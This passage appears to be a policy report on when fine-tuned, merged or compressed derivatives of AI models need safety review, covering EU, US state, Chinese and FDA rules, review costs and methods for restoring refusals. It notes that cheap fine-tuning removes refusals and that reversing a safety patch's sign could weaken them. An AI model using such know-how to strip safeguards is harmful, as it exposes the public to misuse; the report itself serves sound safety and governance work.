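The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risk here means large-scale danger, for example to public health or security, from the most advanced models.

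The Commission also gives an indicative criterion that is easier to check, under which the modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
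|---|---|
| Its training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Not its compute, but that it has systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Not its compute, but that it has no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The fixed figures are each a third of a threshold used to classify models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is advanced enough to pose systemic risk, and the Commission normally treats a language model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose. Most models in either class took more compute than the threshold, so the fixed figure is usually lower than a third of the compute actually used to train the original model. A modifier is therefore more likely to become a provider if the original developer kept its training compute secret.

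A modifier that crosses the threshold has fewer duties than the original developer. It must document only its own changes to the model. It must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, but both need to cover only the data it added. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The documentation and representative requirements don't apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model has systemic risk.

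None of these rules require the modifier to look for safety drift. The documentation has to describe any testing and its results, but the Act sets no safety test that an ordinary general-purpose model must pass. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and reduce the risks. If someone changes such a model enough to become the provider of the new version, the Commission presumes that this version has systemic risk too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, assess the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

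The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They are dated 18 July 2025, and the Commission appears not to have revised them in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same rules. The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

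### Applying the rule to the clinical model

For large language models of the usual kind, the Commission accepts the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, or

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. For the base model in the medical example, this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

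A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴, which is 50,000 times the 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that the firm's fine-tuning took. The Commission allows providers an error of up to 30% in such estimates, but an error of that size wouldn't change the result here.

P is the same for the original training and the fine-tuning, so it cancels out. Full fine-tuning therefore crosses the one-third threshold only if the modifier trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The firm would need more than 5 trillion tokens of clinical dialogue. Training on that many would cost about $3 million, at the same prices that put its actual fine-tuning at about $60. With an adapter, the firm would need about 7.5 trillion tokens, because the software doesn't compute changes to the frozen weights and so does roughly a third less computation per token.

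If the developer had not disclosed how many tokens it used, and the firm could not estimate the number, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That corresponds to about 79 billion tokens, still about 800 times the firm's dataset.

The rule has even less effect on the other people in the example. The volunteer who compressed the firm's checkpoint did no training, and the person who merged it with a storytelling model only averaged the two models' weights. The Commission wants estimates of a merged model's cumulative compute to include the training of the weights that went into it, which matters for the 10²⁵ threshold. But it doesn't say whether the "modification" made by the person merging the models includes all the training behind the second model. If it did, someone could become a provider with a few minutes' work on a laptop, which the Commission presumably didn't intend.

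Distillation is also hard to account for in a compute count. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model but includes the compute used to generate training data from it if that data is not publicly accessible. A modifier could therefore gain a lot from a teacher that took a great deal of compute to train, while adding little to its own total.

### When the original developer changes its own model

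Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the one-third rule applies only to downstream modifiers. For the original developer, a model's lifecycle begins with the large first training run. Any later work on the model by the developer, or by someone else on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release and however much compute it uses.

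The same weights can therefore count as a new model or an old one, depending on who trained them. If the medical firm found 6 trillion tokens of clinical dialogue and trained on them independently, it would become the provider of a new model. There would be no new model if the original developer hired the firm to do the same work. The boundary is less clear when a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's servers, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

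Under this treatment, the original developer's duties continue throughout the model's life. It must keep any required documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made from GLM-5.2 entirely by fine-tuning, would be the same model under the guidelines despite its much stronger cyber skills. If it has systemic risk, Z.ai would have to reassess that risk because of the model's new capabilities, even though it would not count as a new model.

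If a different company had done that fine-tuning with less than a third of GLM-5.2's training compute, it would have a stronger claim that the rules did not apply to it. The claim could still fail, because the main test is whether the capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, and the European Commission says that individual cases always need their own assessment. But the Commission is less flexible in its published answers to common questions, which equate the exceptional cases with modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that made a small but dangerous modification could reasonably cite those answers in its defence.

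### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

Training runs much smaller than the medical firm's have removed a large share of a model's refusals. If the rule were meant to find models whose safety behaviour has changed, a threshold 50,000 times the size of an ordinary commercial fine-tune would be far too high.

The European Commission wanted to impose a provider's duties only on modifiers whose models differ enough from the original to justify them. In its answers to common questions, it explains that the high threshold lets the great majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. It also expects a modification that meets the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which makes a training summary and a copyright policy worth having. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking" because few modifications meet the threshold now, but more may do so as people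 use more compute on them.

The threshold is relative because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. A fixed limit would therefore catch people who modify large models sooner than people who make a similar change to small ones.

These are sensible reasons for limiting paperwork, but the guidelines' argument about models with systemic risk is weaker. The European Commission says that anyone who heavily modifies such a model should be responsible for these risks because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change them. This implies that the original provider can usually foresee the effect of smaller changes. For dangerous capabilities, that may be true if the developer has tried to build the worst derivative it can, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is less plausible if the developer has tested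 only the released checkpoint, and $4,400 of computing was enough to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals.

Removing a model's refusals may not count as a change in any of the three properties the Commission considers. The model can still do the same things across the same range of tasks, and a model as small as the firm's may have no systemic risk to increase. Falling below the threshold means only that a derivative's maker has no new duties as a model provider, so a seller is wrong to present it as evidence of safety.

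### Measuring the change in behaviour

An alternative is to look at how the modified model behaves. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned a study of how this might work. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed two approaches.

The direct approach is to test both models thoroughly and compare either their capability profiles (their overall levels in different skills) or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that the profiles miss. Suppose the base model and its derivative each refuse 90 out of 100 harmful requests. Their scores are identical, but if the ten requests each model accepts have no overlap, the models have treated 20 requests differently.

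The other approach is to predict the change from facts about the modification, such as the method, the amount of data and the compute. This is faster and cheaper, but it works only if those facts predict behaviour, so Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend experiments to find out whether they do. The one-third rule takes this approach. The Commission justifies the rule by the effect it expects a modification of that size to have, and cites no such experiments. The evidence on safety drift suggests that compute would predict refusals poorly, though it may well predict general skills better.

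Even a good measure of behaviour would need a threshold, and the study deliberately leaves that choice to policymakers. It says no answer is objectively correct, and compares the problem to the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once someone has replaced all its parts. On this view, changes such as a more efficient way of doing the same calculations need no new review, but even narrow fine-tuning might matter a great deal if, for example, it makes a model an expert in biological weapons.

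The researchers knew of no way to work out in advance a limit on how much fine-tuning might change a model, and they doubted that anyone would find one soon. There is generally no guarantee of how a deep learning model will adapt to data nobody has seen yet.

### Duties on the finished product

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are much more likely to affect the medical firm. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that other EU safety laws cover and require an outside body to assess. Medical devices can fall into this second group. Software that helps doctors diagnose or choose treatments usually does, but a tool that only tidies up a doctor's notes probably doesn't.

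The firm would have the same duties however much it fine-tuned the model, even if it had put the base model into its product unchanged. It would have to manage the system's risks throughout the system's life, check its data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and make sure the system is accurate and secure. Before selling the system, it would also have to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. The assessment would cover the firm's own product, including the fine-tuned weights, though the firm could use the base model's test results as supporting evidence.

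This comes closer to giving the clinic what it needs, but the Act doesn't prescribe a set of refusal tests. The firm has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. The firm and any outside assessor would decide whether an AI assistant for doctors explaining how to make illegal drugs is a foreseeable risk.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in 2026, postponed them because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Mayer Brown confirms that medical devices remain fully subject to the high-risk rules, unlike machinery, which the Omnibus moved to a separate regime. In the meantime, the firm still has to comply with existing medical device law.

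Systems already in service on those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the firm starts selling its product in 2027 and doesn't change it, the rules might never apply. Fine-tuning the model again in 2029 might make them apply, which gives the firm a reason to leave a flawed model as it is.

The base model's developer may also owe the firm very little information. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to give documentation to companies that build systems on them, but free and open-source releases are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model's architecture, capabilities and limitations, but does not have to share its detailed safety results. A firm that builds on an open model can therefore have the full duties of a high-risk provider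 and less documentation than a competitor that pays for a closed model.

### Substantial modification

Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market needs a new conformity assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

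Under Article 25 of the Act, a company other than the original provider takes over a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the clinic fine-tuned the firm's product on its own patient records, it could become the provider.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, works through several hypothetical cases. CERRE members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised the paper's series, and they have an interest in when the law treats a modified model as a new one.

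| Change | Likely result, according to CERRE |
|---|---|
| An employer extends a tool for ranking job applicants to promotions, adding staff data and video analysis | Substantial modification |
| The seller of that tool replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |
| The maker of a surgical risk score recalibrates it on more recent patients, under a plan declared in advance | Probably not a substantial modification |
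| A company uses a general chat system to build a tool that ranks CVs | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| Personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs | Unclear |

In the CV-ranking case, the company becomes a provider solely because it uses the model for a new purpose, even though nobody changes the model. The one-third rule, by contrast, depends only on the amount of compute used to modify the model.

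The surgical score shows a problem with judging each system separately. In CERRE's example, a hospital feeds the score into a second system that suggests doses of anaesthetic and a third that monitors patients for decline after surgery. After the recalibration, the "high-risk" label covers a slightly different group of patients. The third system may start to miss warning signs even though nobody has changed it, and none of the companies involved has necessarily made a substantial modification. Something similar could happen if the medical firm's fine-tuned model passed its summaries to another hospital program.

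Providers have some choice in how many future changes they plan for. The medical firm could declare in its first assessment that it will retrain the model every three months on new conversations of the same kind, and describe how it will check each version. Retraining within that plan would probably not count as a substantial modification. A broad plan saves the firm repeated assessments, but the firm has to persuade an assessor to accept changes whose effects nobody can predict reliably. A sensible plan would therefore commit the firm to specific tests and pass marks for every new version.

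The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its paper in June 2026. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary AI users into providers of high-risk systems.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 focus on the developers of the largest models. They place few requirements on a company that makes a modest change to another developer's model.

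SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies. The base model in the medical example was trained with about one-sixteenth of that compute. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model, so someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for $60, or even $1 million, would not normally qualify.

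SB 53 does cover later changes by the original developer, which must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers have to decide for themselves when a new checkpoint requires a new report. Under the Commission's approach, by contrast, the developer's updated version remains the same model.

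New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also counted some distilled models as frontier models, if the distillation took more than $5 million of compute. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Fine-tuning would be very unlikely to bring a medical software company under either law.

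An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with derivatives much more directly. Its term "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies of a very large model, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. If the fine-tuning exceeded that compute threshold and cost more than $10 million, the fine-tuned model would have become a covered model in its own right, and the fine-tuner would have been responsible for it.

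SB 1047 set its compute limit at 30% of the 10²⁶ operations that would have brought a model under the bill, close to the Commission's one third. But it would have held the original developer responsible for derivatives made with less compute than the limit. This would have been a serious burden for open-weight developers, because they cannot monitor or recall derivatives. It would also have given them a strong reason to test the worst derivative before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 did not revive the idea.

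### China's filing system

China regulates the public service that uses a model. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, distinguishes between filing a model and registering an application. A company that directly uses a model already on file, for instance through its developer's servers, can follow the lighter procedure of registering its application with the regulator's local office. This lets the company rely on the model's existing clearance. A company that fine-tunes the model is no longer directly using the one on file, so it would probably have to make its own filing.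 Unlike the Commission, the regulator sets no compute threshold for when a modified model counts as new.

A filing also involves tests of the model's answers. Under technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. These tests would detect whether fine-tuning had made a model refuse too little or too much. However, the questions reflect the Chinese government's priorities, which include political content, so a clinical model could pass the tests and still give dangerous advice about drugs.

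Under the 2024 requirements, companies that build on another developer's foundation model also had to use one already on file. A filing for the base model could therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a derivative. The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so the medical firm might not have to file if only doctors in clinics used its product. It probably would have to if patients could talk to the same model through a public app.

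## How much review a derivative needs, and who should do it

The law seldom requires people who fine-tune a model to test the result, and nobody could afford a full safety review of every derivative. Review by comparison is a middle option. The reviewer tests the derivative against a model that has already passed a full review, and relies on the earlier result only as far as the two models match. The EU's Code of Practice allows this for the most advanced AI models, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long done something similar for medical devices.

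### Similar models under the EU Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets a developer do less work on a model that is about as safe as an earlier one (safety and security chapter, Appendix 2). The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model", which means meeting three conditions:

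- It has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has the report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025 meets this condition without any assessment.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. It assumes it for another company's model only if the developer has the weights and everything else that a full assessment would need.
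- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
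- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to suspect an increase.

A developer whose model qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months. The developer must still assess the model itself, justify the comparison in its report and report serious incidents.

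Under the Code, a reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. Developers who relied on it then have six months to find another reference model or do all the work they had skipped, so each developer has to keep track of which earlier model it relied on.

These rules cover few people who make derivatives, because they are voluntary and apply only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the most popular starting point for new derivatives. The medical firm's base model is probably too small for the safety chapter to apply to its developer either.

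### Applying the conditions to a fine-tuned model

The medical firm could still use the test if the developer of its base model had completed the full assessment, because the base model could then serve as the reference. The comparison would work fairly well for biological weapons. Training on clinical dialogue opens no obvious new route to a weapon, and a few quick benchmarks would show whether the model's knowledge of dangerous biology had increased sharply. If it hadn't, the firm could reasonably rely on the developer's result.

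The benchmark condition is less suited to behaviour because it treats a higher score as more dangerous. That is right for a virology test but wrong for a test that counts refusals, where a lower score is worse. If the firm ran only capability benchmarks, it would pass a model that had become slightly less able and much more compliant, like the medical model that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned.

The condition about known differences covers behaviour and safeguards, so it might exclude a model whose refusals have weakened. A firm that never tested refusals could claim to know of no difference, but the condition also depends on what the firm could foresee. Several years of published research on safety drift make weaker refusals foreseeable in almost any fine-tuned model. On a strict reading, then, hardly any fine-tune would qualify until someone had tested its refusals. This would be a sensible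 rule, but the Code doesn't state it explicitly.

The result also depends heavily on the margin of error the firm treats as "negligible". Suppose a derivative is exactly as capable as its base model, and the firm runs ten independent benchmarks. By chance, the derivative will score higher on each one about half the time, so the probability that it scores no higher on any of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the firm sets each margin so that an unchanged model exceeds it only 5% of the time, the probability of passing all ten rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With wider margins, more unchanged models would pass, but so would more models that had become more capable. A firm should therefore fix its margins before it sees the scores.

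Even a perfect comparison under Appendix 2 would cover only systemic risks, not the clinic's main worries, such as wrong doses and missed emergencies.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

In the United States, regulatory review of a medical device starts with its intended use. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (the predicate). The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) contrasts this with premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, in which the manufacturer must show independently that the device is safe and effective.

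The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is at least as safe and effective, and that the difference raises no safety or performance questions that didn't apply to the predicate. The more the two devices differ in ways that could affect safety, the more evidence the FDA needs. By law, it may ask only for the minimum evidence needed to complete the comparison.

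If a device fails the comparison because its intended use is new, the FDA generally won't consider its performance data under 510(k), and the device has to go through premarket approval or, if eligible, a separate route for novel devices. If it fails only because data is missing, the manufacturer can apply again with more data.

Under these rules, the medical firm couldn't get its product cleared by comparing it with the base model, because the base model isn't a medical device and its developer says it isn't meant for diagnosis. The firm would have to compare its product with a clinical product that the FDA had already cleared. The base model's safety tests could at most support the application. Someone reviewing an AI model could sensibly follow the same order and check whether the new use matches the reviewed one before looking at any scores.

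A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, so devices can form long chains in which small differences may accumulate. The same could happen with models. If each generation's refusal rate on harmful requests is allowed to be 3 percentage points lower than its parent's, a family that starts at 95% can fall to 80% in five generations without failing any comparison. To prevent this, a reviewer can compare each derivative with its last fully reviewed ancestor as well as with its parent. The Code seems to require this, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemptions has skipped parts of it.

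DePuy's ASR XL hip implant is a well-known failure of the 510(k) route. The FDA cleared it in 2005 by comparison with earlier implants, and the company recalled it in 2010 after about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. One case can't show how often chains of these comparisons fail, and devices with full approval sometimes fail too.

The FDA has also worried about which predicates manufacturers choose. By law, a device can't be a predicate if the FDA itself has taken it off the market or a court has found that it breaks certain rules. But most recalls are voluntary, so a device with a recalled design can remain a valid predicate. The FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) recommended checking for injury reports, safety warnings and design-related recalls, and choosing a predicate that manufacturers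 had tested with well-established methods. If every available predicate has a known problem, the manufacturer should explain how the new device deals with it.

The FDA had earlier considered drawing public attention to devices cleared using predicates more than ten years old. Public comments persuaded it that age was a poor guide, since an old implant may have years of safety data, while a recent software predicate is more likely to have modern security features. Language models are closer to the software case because an old review may predate the tests that would have found a flaw.

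The draft also describes how a manufacturer can cite several predicates when it combines features from devices with the same intended use. Similarly, a reviewer should compare a merged model with every parent model whose clearance it relies on, because averaging two safe models may produce one that behaves like neither.

### Changes agreed in advance

If the medical firm retrains its model every few months, even a light review each time could become a burden. The FDA lets makers of AI device software agree on future changes when they first apply, through a "predetermined change control plan". It issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A manufacturer can make the changes in its plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), but some other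 changes still require one. The plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

The medical firm's plan might allow it to retrain the same base model every three months on new conversations from the same kind of clinic. It would release a new version only if the refusal rate stayed within 3 points of the rate for the version the FDA originally cleared, and if clinicians found no more dosing errors than in that version. Comparing each new version with the original would prevent small declines from adding up. The plan would not cover a switch to a different base model.

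Such a plan lets the firm proceed without asking permission each time, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests. Skipping the permission step is reasonable if the firm has committed to pass marks it can't change later.

### What should trigger a review

A graded scheme for derivatives could depend on the kind of change, the field of use, the model's reach and whether anyone removed its safeguards. The Code already has similar triggers for the developers it covers, who must update their reports if, for example, further training, new tools or new uses have materially changed the model or how people use it. A serious incident or a better method of testing can also require an update. When a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing that change.

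How much review a derivative needs depends more on the kind of change than on its size. A copy of a model behaves like the original, but a few minutes of fine-tuning can remove many of its refusals. The European Commission's one-third rule is therefore a poor way to decide which derivatives need safety tests, though it may be useful for allocating paperwork.

How much harm an ordinary mistake can do depends on what the model is used for. The same fine-tuning might be acceptable in a tool that drafts advertisements but not in one that advises nurses.

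A model's wide reach is a reason to test it even if its use seems harmless, because a small fault can affect many people. Downloads are only a rough measure of reach, so a seller should also count its users.

A derivative whose safeguards were deliberately removed needs a different kind of review. Testing whether it refuses dangerous requests is pointless, because its maker has already announced that it doesn't. It is more useful to check whether the original developer tested a version without refusals before release. If that version posed little risk of severe misuse, the derivative probably doesn't either, but nobody should offer it to the public as a model that has passed a safety review.

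The table shows one way to turn these triggers into tests. In "paired" tests, the derivative and its reviewed ancestor get the same prompts. Wide use would move a model in the second or third row down at least one row.

| Derivative | What to test | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy with the same hash and configuration | Nothing beyond the hash and the settings | Host |
| Compressed or converted copy | Paired tests of harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and general ability | Whoever made the copy |
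| Fine-tune, adapter or merge for low-stakes use | The same tests, in users' own languages and formats, plus everyday questions | Modifier |
| Model for medicine, lending or another high-stakes field | All of these, plus realistic tasks, long conversations, calibration and leaks of training data, with experts reading a sample | Modifier, then deployer |
| Model trained to gain a potentially dangerous skill | Tests of that skill with refusals removed | Modifier, with outside testers |
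| Model with safeguards deliberately removed | Whether an earlier worst-case test covers its capabilities | Host and deployer |

A paired test can be fairly small. Suppose the reviewer will accept a drop of up to 3 points in refusals. If the models really refuse equally often but respond differently to 4% of prompts, half in each direction, the reviewer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.04 / 0.03² ≈ 350

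prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the drop is within the limit. If the models respond differently to 10% of prompts, the number rises to about 870. Running several hundred prompts through two models costs a few dollars of computing. Expert time costs more. A clinician who spends three minutes on each of 200 answers needs ten hours.

### Who is responsible

The modifier should normally run the tests. It chose the training data, has both checkpoints and can change the recipe if something goes wrong. Seth and colleagues also conclude that the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage. Some repairs need the original training data, and that developer may be the only one who has it.

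The deployer, meaning whoever puts the model in front of users, often knows things the modifier doesn't, because it chooses the instructions, filters and search tools, any of which can change how the model behaves. A clinic can't run a laboratory, but it can require paired test results before buying and try the product on its own cases. If the modifier is an anonymous volunteer, the deployer has nobody to ask and should either do the modifier's tests itself or choose another model.

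The original developer can't test derivatives that don't exist yet, so its main job is to test the most dangerous derivative it can build before releasing the model. It could also make everyone else's reviews much easier by publishing its refusal prompts, its grading method and the base model's replies. Modifiers might train on published prompts to get a better score, so the developer might keep some back for independent laboratories.

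In their 2024 policy brief, Henderson and colleagues argued that developers should warn customers that a base model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. They also wanted policymakers to encourage companies to share their safeguards, so that customers could restore them after fine-tuning. They had found that most companies kept these private, even when they released the model. The Code has since listed tools that help others reduce risks as an example of a safety measure, but it doesn't require developers to provide them.

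A host such as Hugging Face can see which derivatives are becoming popular and run cheap automatic tests on them. It can also label models whose makers have removed the safeguards. It usually can't see what a model is for or which filters a product adds, so it shouldn't decide whether a clinical model is safe.

Responsibility also has to continue when another developer builds on a model. When the customer-service company fine-tunes a merge that descends from the medical firm's model, the company becomes the modifier of the new checkpoint. The medical firm remains responsible for the accuracy of what it published about its own checkpoint.

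### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A derivative that fails its tests isn't necessarily useless. Seth and colleagues built a software library, SafeTune, that brings together four ways to restore refusals:

- Patching changes the finished weights without further training. One version gives the original model extra safety training, works out how its weights changed, and adds a fraction of that change to the derivative. It takes seconds.
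- Protected retraining repeats the fine-tuning with a safeguard built into the process. It takes hours and needs the original training data.
- Unlearning trains the finished model to stop giving harmful replies. It needs examples of what to forget and what to keep.
- Steering leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal signals while it answers. The repair disappears if someone runs the weights without it.

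The table gives the average share of harmful requests refused in seven tests, with one method of each of the first three kinds.

| Model and training data | Original | After fine-tuning | Patched | Retrained with protection | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
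| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

All twelve repairs helped by this measure, and nine of the repaired models refused more than the original had. But the average leaves out refusals of harmless requests, and Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher refusal rate as certification. One patching method left a model unable to solve any problem in a school mathematics test, and several protected-retraining methods hardly did better than ordinary fine-tuning. Each result also comes from a single run.

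The medical case is probably closer to what a firm could expect. The best patch took 4.3 seconds and raised the clinical assistant's refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0%, recovering about half of what fine-tuning had removed. The assistant's medical exam score also rose slightly, from 50.6% to 53.1%. But in a separate run, another patch applied at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, so a careless repair can evidently do more harm than the original fine-tuning.

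In the lending case, the researchers combined a patch with steering. Refusals of general harmful requests rose to 97.5%, above the original 91.5%. Discriminatory justifications fell from 95.8% of replies to 83.3%, still well above the original 66.7%. A lender that checked only general refusals would have concluded that the repair had fully worked.

*Safety Direction Adapter* tries a cheaper approach, with one patch for all derivatives of the same base model. The researchers ran harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and took the average difference in its internal signals as a "safety direction", v. In the version they tested most widely, each layer of the model has its own v. They then changed selected weight matrices W by

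ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

The patch multiplies the part of a matrix's output along the direction v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged, so a λ of 0.2 makes that part 20% stronger. For a small model, finding the directions takes one or two minutes on one graphics processor, and anyone can attach the patch to a derivative or remove it.

Scores in the next table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The overall score also includes resistance to cyber misuse and general ability.

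| Base model | Derivatives tested | Safety | Answering harmless prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 50.9 → 59.3 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 36.1 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 43.3 → 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 66.0 → 67.2 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 46.7 → 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 52.7 → 58.3 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 50.8 → 50.5 |

In all four families, the patch raised average safety above the original chat model's level but also made the derivatives refuse more harmless prompts. The gain in overall score was smaller in the larger models and disappeared at 27 billion parameters. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives scored lower overall with the patch than without it, which the averages don't show. For one of them, calculating the direction from a different set of harmless prompts turned a 1.8-point loss into a 0.5-point gain.

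These figures are rough, because the three language models that graded the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. For some groups of models, relying on a single grader could turn a measured safety gain into a measured loss. The study also didn't test attackers who adapt their prompts to the patch. Anyone who reversed the patch's sign could use it to weaken refusals.

A host could distribute a patch like this for every popular base model, and many derivatives would probably benefit. But applying the patch creates a new set of weights or a new configuration, which needs the same paired tests. Those tests should include harmless requests, since the most likely side effect is that the model refuses them too often.

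### What it would cost

Suppose that only 1% of the 3 million models on Hugging Face needed a full review, and that each review took 20 working days. The Code gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate time for evaluation teams to design, run and analyse their tests for most systemic risks. The total is

30,000 × 20 = 600,000 team-days

or about 2,400 team-years, at 250 working days a year. With four people in a team, it would occupy 9,600 people for a year. This is likely to be an underestimate of a full review, because the Code's 20 days cover only the evaluations and not the rest of the risk assessment.

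If the site gained another million models a year and 1% of them needed a full review, those reviews would take another 800 team-years of work every year. There are probably not enough qualified testers, and those who exist are more useful testing new base models.

A graded scheme would be far cheaper. Suppose that, of the same 30,000 models, 27,000 needed half a day of mostly automatic paired tests, 2,900 needed five days because of their field or reach, and 100 needed the full 20 days. The total would be

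13,500 + 14,500 + 2,000 = 30,000 team-days

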